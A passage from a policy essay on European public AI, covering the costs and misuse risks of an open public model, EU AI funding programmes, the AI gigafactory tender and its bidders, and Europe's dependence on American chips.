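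Competition law is slow, however. The European Commission received complaints about Google's shopping service in 2009, and the case ended in 2024. The Digital Markets Act was supposed to be faster, but in April 2026 two proceedings against Google's parent company had been running for more than 25 months, against a target of 12. The German commission was also not neutral, since its members included executives from Deutsche Telekom and the Schwarz Group, which both sell cloud services in competition with the American hyperscalers. Even so, its argument usefully complements the white paper's. Enforcement can make it easier to change suppliers, but it can't produce a model with published training data, which requires funding.

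### Can a public model keep up?

Sieker and colleagues admit that rapid obsolescence makes large public investments in a model hard to justify. A government that spent €100 million on its model in the first year would need about €3.9 billion in the fifth if its costs grew 2.5-fold a year, the estimated rate for training runs.

A government could spend much less if it accepted a model some distance behind the leading ones, since better algorithms and distillation keep lowering the cost of matching older models. Tarkowski and Sieker seem undecided about this. They write that Europe's public models "need to be state of the art", and in the next sentence that matching the strongest commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz is clearer that Germany should stop competing on scale and concentrate on efficient algorithms and on AI that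 uses the specialist knowledge of German industry. Its academic commentary rules out building the next big language model as a goal.

Fully open-source models are also open-weight, so the best of them must be at least as many months behind the closed models as the best open-weight models are in late 2026. They are probably further behind, because the leading open-weight developers have usually not released their training data. A capstone model at the frontier would therefore be something new, beyond what OLMo's developers already do.

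Someone also has to run the model once it is trained. The French government gave BLOOM, an earlier open model, time on a public supercomputer, but Sieker and colleagues write that deployment remains a major hurdle even with that kind of support. They conclude that governments must fund the running costs of a capstone model permanently. Based on the upper estimate for ChatGPT in 2023, a popular public service would cost about $255 million a year to run. It would compete with schools and hospitals for money, and a later government could cut its funding even if that funding was meant to be permanent.

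### The risk of misuse

A powerful open model could also help people do harm. Sieker and colleagues recommend public funding for safety research and testing tools, but they don't say what a government should do if tests show that its capstone model is dangerous.

Safety training offers limited protection once a model is open. Groeneveld and colleagues found that, in a standard test, OLMo's base model produced toxic text 81% of the time, and the version with full post-training less than 2%. They released both, as expected of a fully open project, so anyone who wants the model without its safety training can download the base version. Offensive text from a small model is a minor problem, but people could avoid the safety training in the same way if an equally open model were able to help someone break into a hospital's computers.

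Groeneveld and colleagues defend their release of OLMo partly by arguing that comparable models were already available under permissive licences, so a stricter licence would not have removed the overall risk. This is a good argument for OLMo, but it fails for a capstone model at the frontier, because no comparable open model would exist yet and the public release would create the new risk.

The case for public AI is stronger if governments aim a little below the frontier. A capstone model that only matched the open-weight models already in circulation would add little danger and cost much less than a frontier model. It would also have published training data and a developer that answers to the public, which those open-weight models usually lack. Such a model would be capable enough for a town's chatbot, but researchers who need the most capable systems would still have to go to the companies.

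## Could Europe's AI spending put these remedies into practice?

The European Union already has several AI programmes with large budgets, so a public AI programme would not start from nothing. Tarkowski and Sieker worry that this money could leave Europe more dependent on foreign companies, because little in the programmes stops it from subsidising proprietary AI. Suppose the EU gives a start-up €1 million to build chatbots for town halls, and the start-up spends €600,000 of it on access to a closed American model. Most of the grant leaves Europe. It also helps the American provider gain indirect customers, since every town that buys the chatbot relies on its model and would pay more if the provider later raised its prices.

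In *Building Europe’s Public AI Stack* (2026), a blog post he wrote alone, Sieker warns that Europe "will have paid for infrastructure that others ultimately steer". Neither text documents a grant that ended this way, so the warning is about how the Commission has designed the programmes. The gigafactories are now far enough along to test his warning.

### The programmes and the conditions

The European Commission announced all five of these programmes in 2025.

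| Programme | What it plans | What Tarkowski and Sieker want changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Continent Action Plan | More computing capacity, better access to data, AI in strategic sectors | Treat the layers of the stack as one system, with public goals and open source at its centre |
| InvestAI | €50 billion of public money to attract €150 billion from private investors; includes the gigafactories | Give public AI priority in the use of computing power, and run the gigafactories for many clients |
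| Apply AI | More than €1 billion for putting AI to use, through 11 sector programmes | Require universal access and public control in return for funding |
| Frontier AI Initiative, part of Apply AI | European models with leading capabilities | Make open source a fixed condition |
| Data Union Strategy | Data labs inside the EU's AI factories, more shared datasets | Turn the labs into stewards of a data commons, and clarify the law on training data |

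Most of these changes are cheap because they attach conditions to money the EU plans to spend anyway. The open-source condition would do the most to address the subsidy problem. If the start-up had to build on an open model and publish its improvements, a town could hire another company to run its chatbot, and the next start-up would not need a grant for the same work. Hyperscalers could still take part, since Amazon can host an open model and charge for the computing like any other provider, but they would have to compete for that business.

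The EU has been careless about licences before. In 2025 its Large AI Grand Challenge awarded four companies €1 million and eight million hours of computing time. The winners had to publish their research findings or release their models under "an open-source license for non-commercial use". That is a contradiction, because open-source licences must permit commercial use. A European business could not build a product on a model released under a non-commercial licence.

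Tarkowski and Sieker consider the Frontier AI Initiative the most important of the programmes because it could produce the capstone model, which they now describe as a family of models. Earlier European efforts were small. OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project to develop open multilingual models, received nearly €40 million, or about 1% of what the Commission expects a single gigafactory to cost.

The Commission spent €336 million between 2021 and 2024 on 14 "data spaces", where organisations in the same sector share data voluntarily. Tarkowski and Sieker say these have not given AI developers enough data to train on. They also want the Commission to confirm that the EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining cover AI training. That would help every AI developer in Europe, including those whose closed models Tarkowski and Sieker would rather not subsidise.

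### Who would use a gigafactory?

Hess and Sieker argue that the Commission planned the gigafactories as if a shortage of computing power were Europe's main problem, and gave too little thought to who would use them. An idle chip costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one, because the owner has already paid for it and it loses value either way. If half the chips stand idle, each hour sold has to recover twice as much of the purchase price as it would if all were in use.

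To see how private companies deal with this, Hess and Sieker collected public information on existing and planned clusters of more than 30,000 GPUs in the United States and Europe, added data from Epoch AI, and sorted the clusters by user. Some AI labs build their own, as xAI did in Memphis. Others act as anchor customers, committing to use most or all of a new data centre before it opens. Anthropic does this at Project Rainier, a 455-megawatt Amazon site in Indiana. In the remaining clusters, many clients rent capacity on demand.

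An EU gigafactory could serve either one anchor customer or many clients. The first option suits the Commission's original aim of training frontier models, but it requires a customer with enormous, steady demand. By Hess and Sieker's count, five labs, none of them European, had trained 25 of the 36 models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by October 2025.

Mistral, the obvious anchor customer and still the only European company on the list, is securing computing capacity elsewhere. It had already agreed to use a large private site in France when Hess and Sieker wrote. It has since announced a $1.2 billion data centre investment in Sweden and raised hundreds of millions of euros for a facility near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*.

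Hess and Sieker doubt that large labs will appear in Europe once the chips are there, though the Commission could argue that Europe has few such labs because it has had few large data centres. They also blame the loss of researchers to the United States and stricter limits on training data, and a gigafactory would fix neither. Mistral's example supports them a little, since a European lab that could raise money got computing power without waiting for the EU.

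They therefore prefer the multi-client model, in which start-ups, established companies, universities and public bodies share a site. Each would need only modest computing power. The town could run its chatbot there, for instance, and a car supplier could train a model to predict when machines will fail. But the gigafactory would have to compete with neoclouds, which are often cheaper. One of them, Sesterce, has announced two French sites of 500,000 GPUs each by 2030, five times the minimum for a gigafactory. Several neoclouds are also European, so a gigafactory can't rely on being European to win customers. Hess and Sieker want it to offer help for newcomers, ready-made software and continuing technical support as well as chips.

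Hess and Sieker reach this conclusion largely by elimination. Their evidence that Europe lacks huge customers does not show that its small ones have enough work for 100,000 GPUs. By leaving out clusters below 30,000 GPUs, they probably miss much of the computing that smaller European users rely on. Many entries in their tables have no capacity figure, and they list one xAI expansion under 2029 in one table and 2026 in another. They acknowledge that demand from smaller users is hard to estimate, so they want bidders to submit letters of intent from future customers.

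Better evidence has since come from Munich, where Deutsche Telekom opened a smaller AI data centre in February 2026. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that it had sold out by November and that Telekom was doubling the number of chips. Its users include Siemens, Daimler Truck and the developers of a German language model called Soofi. Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member in charge, said that operators can get money, land and even electricity, and that the real work is finding customers. He added that medium-sized companies need advice before they can build anything useful. This is close to what Hess and Sieker predicted.

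Even after its expansion, the Munich site will be much smaller than a gigafactory. It will draw 20 megawatts, while Hess and Sieker list 150 megawatts for xAI's first cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the gap in computing capacity may be narrower, but a gigafactory would still need several times as many customers as Munich.

Critics outside Sieker's circle have similar doubts. Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, ask whether the sites will turn out to be "cathedrals in the desert". As late as March 2026, Hess (2026) wrote in slides that there was "no agreement on the purpose" of the gigafactories.

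### How much money is there?

Both of Sieker's briefs describe a €20 billion fund that would cover about a third of the capital costs at up to five gigafactories. That implies total investment of €60 billion, or €12 billion a site. The official call for bids in July 2026 covers up to seven sites for much less, about €30 billion in total or a little over €4 billion each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Four sites would have at least 75,000 advanced chips and three at least 100,000.

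The difference is too large for inflation or chip prices to explain. €20 billion over five sites is €4 billion each, close to the Commission's later estimate of the full cost per site. The €20 billion was probably nearer to the total investment than to the public third of it. If so, the briefs overstated the public contribution by a factor of about three.

The largest American companies put $218 billion into physical infrastructure in 2024 alone. Even €60 billion, spread over several years, would be roughly a third of that, and the €30 billion in the call is about a sixth.

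Governments have secured only about €2 billion of the €30 billion, or 7%. The EU has committed about €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion from the EU depends on its budget after 2027. If that money arrives and member states match it, the public share will reach about €10 billion, and private investors will have to find the other €20 billion.

### The tender and the bidders

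Public authorities promise to buy computing time once a site is running, which makes them anchor customers, but they will not pay for construction. Bidders must also show evidence of other demand, such as letters of intent and signed contracts. Hess and Sieker recommended this, although the Commission may have arrived at it independently.

The rest of the demand can come from anywhere. Zuzanna Warso points out in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the tender rules also allow hyperscalers to be anchor customers, and that the services they run in the gigafactories may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. Microsoft, for example, could rent a large part of an EU-backed data centre and sell closed AI services from it to European towns. The rule exists regardless of who reports it, but Warso works at the same think tank as Tarkowski, so this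 doesn't independently confirm the January warning.

Other conditions limit the damage. A company under EU control must coordinate each gigafactory, core technical work must take place in the EU, and bidders need a plan for European-controlled software by the fourth year. A hyperscaler that rents space is easier to replace than one that owns the building, and its rent goes to a European operator. But the towns that buy its services would depend on it as much as before, and an operator with one dominant tenant would have to worry about losing that tenant.

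This could become a common arrangement. By 2028 Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of the demand for European data centres, according to a Commission forecast that Open Future cites. The forecast comes from the impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, a bill meant to expand Europe's cloud and data-centre capacity. If the act only makes data centres easier to build, those three companies may fill most of the new space.

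European companies have been hesitant about the gigafactories. Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that the project had originally offered operators 30–35% guaranteed use, but that the percentage now applied only to the computing equipment, which made it 10–15% at most in practice. He said operators also had to keep 60% of capacity available for the public sector. Telekom's investors could not finance that, Bernhard reports. Höttges was bargaining in public and had a reason to make the terms sound bad. But if Telekom can't finance the project on these terms with a sold-out AI data centre, bidders with fewer customers will struggle to do so.

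The timetable has slipped several times. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, first planned the call for "February 2026 or later" (EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*). It launched the call on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before a deadline proves little, since companies often submit at the last moment. In November EuroHPC kept 3 December for the large sites but gave bidders for the medium-sized ones until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

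As the first of these deadlines arrived, the construction company Hochtief reportedly lost two important partners for its planned bid, the telecoms group Vodafone and the German cloud company Ionos. Seyfferth (2026), in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*, credits the story to the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. The website that published Seyfferth's article had reported a day earlier that Google was planning to spend $17 billion on a data-centre campus in Georgia, enough to pay for about three gigafactories. Unlike Google, which can fill such a campus with its own work, Hochtief needs partners who can bring customers.

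Agence Europe reports that the selected operators will have up to 18 months from signing to start running their sites. Even if they sign early in 2027, some sites may not open until the second half of 2028. A medium-sized site can start with 25,000 chips, no more than the EU's largest existing AI factory has.

### Could a public model be the anchor customer?

Tarkowski and Sieker want both a multi-client gigafactory and a family of public models near the frontier. These aims seem to conflict, since training a leading model needs one large customer. Hess and Sieker briefly suggest reserving some of the computing power for public AI models, which could resolve the conflict.

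One gigafactory could probably supply enough computing power for a capable public model, even if public authorities reserved only a third of its chips and left the rest to other clients. If 100,000 H100 chips could have trained GPT-4 in four days, a third of them could do the same job in about 12 days, and a job ten times as large in four months. Building the model would still require a team of researchers, good data and a government willing to pay for the experiments that come before a final training run.

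The EU has to decide how to use the computing time it buys. It could put that time toward a model that anyone can use, which would also directly address the worry about subsidies.

### Does buying Nvidia's chips reduce dependence?

A European gigafactory will run mainly on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure access to hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Techzine reports that 18 members of the European Parliament had warned about depending on a single chip supplier. Having three suppliers gives an operator some bargaining power over prices, but all three are subject to US export controls.

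Tarkowski and Sieker accept this kind of dependence. They define resilience as the ability to keep critical services going under stress. They suggest that computing power for defence and health care should be located in the EU and run by European companies, even if the parts come from abroad.

Buying American chips can make sense because it reduces Europe's most urgent kind of dependence. In a serious dispute between the United States and Europe, an American cloud company could cut off a hospital's AI system the same day. If the hospital used a European provider instead, the chips that provider already owned would keep working. A ban on new chips would do its damage over several years, as the old ones wore out or fell behind, so Europe would have time to negotiate or find another supplier. Europe would still depend on the United States for new chips, and on CUDA and its updates. The benefit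 disappears if the hospital still uses a closed American model through an API, wherever the chips are.

Tarkowski and Sieker hope to get further through an alliance of mid-sized economies, with the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, South Korea, Brazil and India as possible partners. The allies could share data centres, datasets and software and develop open models together. This would spread the cost, and a country that later left could keep the models already published. South Korea would also bring its memory-chip makers, whose products go into most AI chips. But EU members have struggled to agree on what their own gigafactories are for, and some needed extra time just to approve the money, so adding six more governments would make such decisions slower.

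### How far do the critics disagree?

Sieker takes a position between two opposing camps. The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research organisation, opposes excluding foreign providers. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), it pressed the EU to protect European sovereignty when selecting the operators.

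Tarkowski and Sieker agree with the first camp that Europe can't and shouldn't build everything itself. Excluding a foreign supplier can leave a hospital with a worse or more expensive service, and they would keep foreign components. They disagree with it about who should run the most sensitive systems. Supporters of a rule that only European companies may operate computing for defence and health care have to show that the extra security justifies the risk of worse or more expensive service. That is easier to show for a military system than for a town's chatbot.

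The European AI Forum's members would gain customers if the EU favoured European companies, so they support sovereignty partly out of self-interest. Tarkowski and Sieker care less about the owner's nationality. A closed model from a French company would reduce Europe's exposure to American politics, but a town using it would still have no say over its price or rules.

They are also more sceptical about AI spending than most people who ask for more of it. They write that the benefits of AI remain unproven and that every euro spent on it is a euro less for something else. That is a reason to start with a few gigafactories and add more as those fill up, roughly as Telekom did in Munich, rather than build seven before anyone knows who needs them.
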